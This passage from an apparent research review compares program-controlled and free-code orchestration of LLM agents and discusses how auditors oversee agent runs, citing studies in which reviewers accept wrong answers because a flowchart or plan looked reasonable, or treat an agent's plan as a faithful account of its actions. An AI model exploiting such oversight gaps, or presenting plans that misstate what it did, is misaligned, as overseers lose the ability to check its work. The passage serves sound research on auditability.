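A run is more predictable when a program controls it, but a model can adapt the run to what it finds. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this tradeoff by comparing ordinary RLMs with a restricted version called λ-RLM. An ordinary RLM can write any code to divide a long text and combine the answers. In λ-RLM, software arranges a small set of tested operations, such as splitting and filtering, and the model answers questions about the pieces.

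The restriction lets the software calculate the number of model calls in advance. If it splits the text into *k* pieces at each of *d* levels, it makes *k*ᵈ + 1 calls, where the extra call identifies the type of task. For example, a run that splits the text into four pieces at each of two levels makes 17 calls. An auditor who found 25 calls in the trace would know that the run did not follow its plan.

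Roy and colleagues tried nine models on four tasks. The fixed operations gave higher accuracy in 29 of the 36 comparisons, but the advantage depended on the model:

| Models | Fixed operations did better | Free code did better |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12 | 0 |
| Medium | 11 | 1 |
| Strong | 6 | 6 |

Free code did best on questions about software projects, where strong models divided the code by function or reread files. The fixed operations couldn't express those strategies. All nine models are now old, and current ones may use free code better.

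Running times also varied more with free code. Its slowest run took 8.9 times as long as its fastest, compared with 4.3 times for the fixed operations. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) describes an RLM that spent more than 12 minutes on one question, repeatedly rechecking answers it had already found.

For the permission audit, the choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. If missing one file could expose customers' data, the user will want a loop that checks all forty files. A lead agent that can change its plan may avoid dozens of false alarms when nobody knows how the application handles permissions.

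A program can also make room for some adaptation. The permission audit could begin with one subagent that looks for shared permission tests:

```javascript
const shared = await agent('Find any code that tests permissions for several files.')
```

The program would then include `shared` in every checker's prompt. All forty files would still get a checker, and an auditor could see what the checkers had been told. But this prepares the program only for situations its author anticipated.

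### The missing test with auditors

No published study appears to have given auditors a program and a conversation's transcript for the same work and measured which helped them find more faults. The experiments above offer only indirect evidence:

| Experiment | Who wrote the control program | More than one agent? | Closest thing to a measure of auditability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lwin and Kumar | People | No | Variation in accuracy between runs |
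| Dennis and colleagues | People, with a model choosing branches | No | None |
| *LLM-as-Code* | People | No | None |
| O'Connor | The model | In the games, but hardly ever on benchmarks | Traces used to score the games |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model | Yes | Similarity between code for short and long tasks |
| Trooskens and colleagues | The model, within people's templates | No | Identical outputs for identical inputs |
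| Roy and colleagues | People in one version, the model in the other | Repeated calls to one model | Number of calls known in advance |

Stability is a poor measure of auditability, because a program can give the same wrong answer every time. Single-agent results also reveal little about handovers, where one agent's mistake becomes another's instruction. Neither ClawArena-Team, the benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, nor the SymTrace experiments provide the missing evidence, because they don't isolate the effect of using a program.

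*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest test with people. In three studies, 12 participants each checked the work of a web-browsing agent. One study compared three summaries of a finished run: a flowchart of the process, a set of citations, and a list of the task's requirements. Participants found the fewest errors with the flowchart and the most with the requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

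An orderly orchestration program could reassure its readers in the same way. A flowchart of a finished run isn't a program, and 12 people is a small group, but developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) showed a similar tendency. Several treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done and judged the output by how good the plan looked.

People may also check code superficially even when they can see it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants reviewed an agent's code that handled charges and refunds. They could have exposed a fault by testing whether a charge followed by an equal refund left a balance of zero. In 23 instances, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given.

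The instructions to the auditor matter too. *EAIR* (2026) had a model audit records of 100 multi-agent runs. When the model was given a structured procedure, 80 of its 81 findings cited steps that someone could look up in the record. When it was only asked for an audit, 42 of 87 did. A fair test of programs against transcripts would therefore have to give both groups of auditors the same procedure, time and planted faults.

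A direct comparison would also have to separate the effect of the program from the effect of using more agents. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) proposes comparing no subagents, a fixed number of subagents, and delegation that adapts during the run, all with the same tools. Researchers would need to plan such a test in advance, because ordinary projects don't reliably keep the necessary records. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) examined the audit trails of projects built with coding agents and found that three had no transcripts left and a fourth had only metadata.
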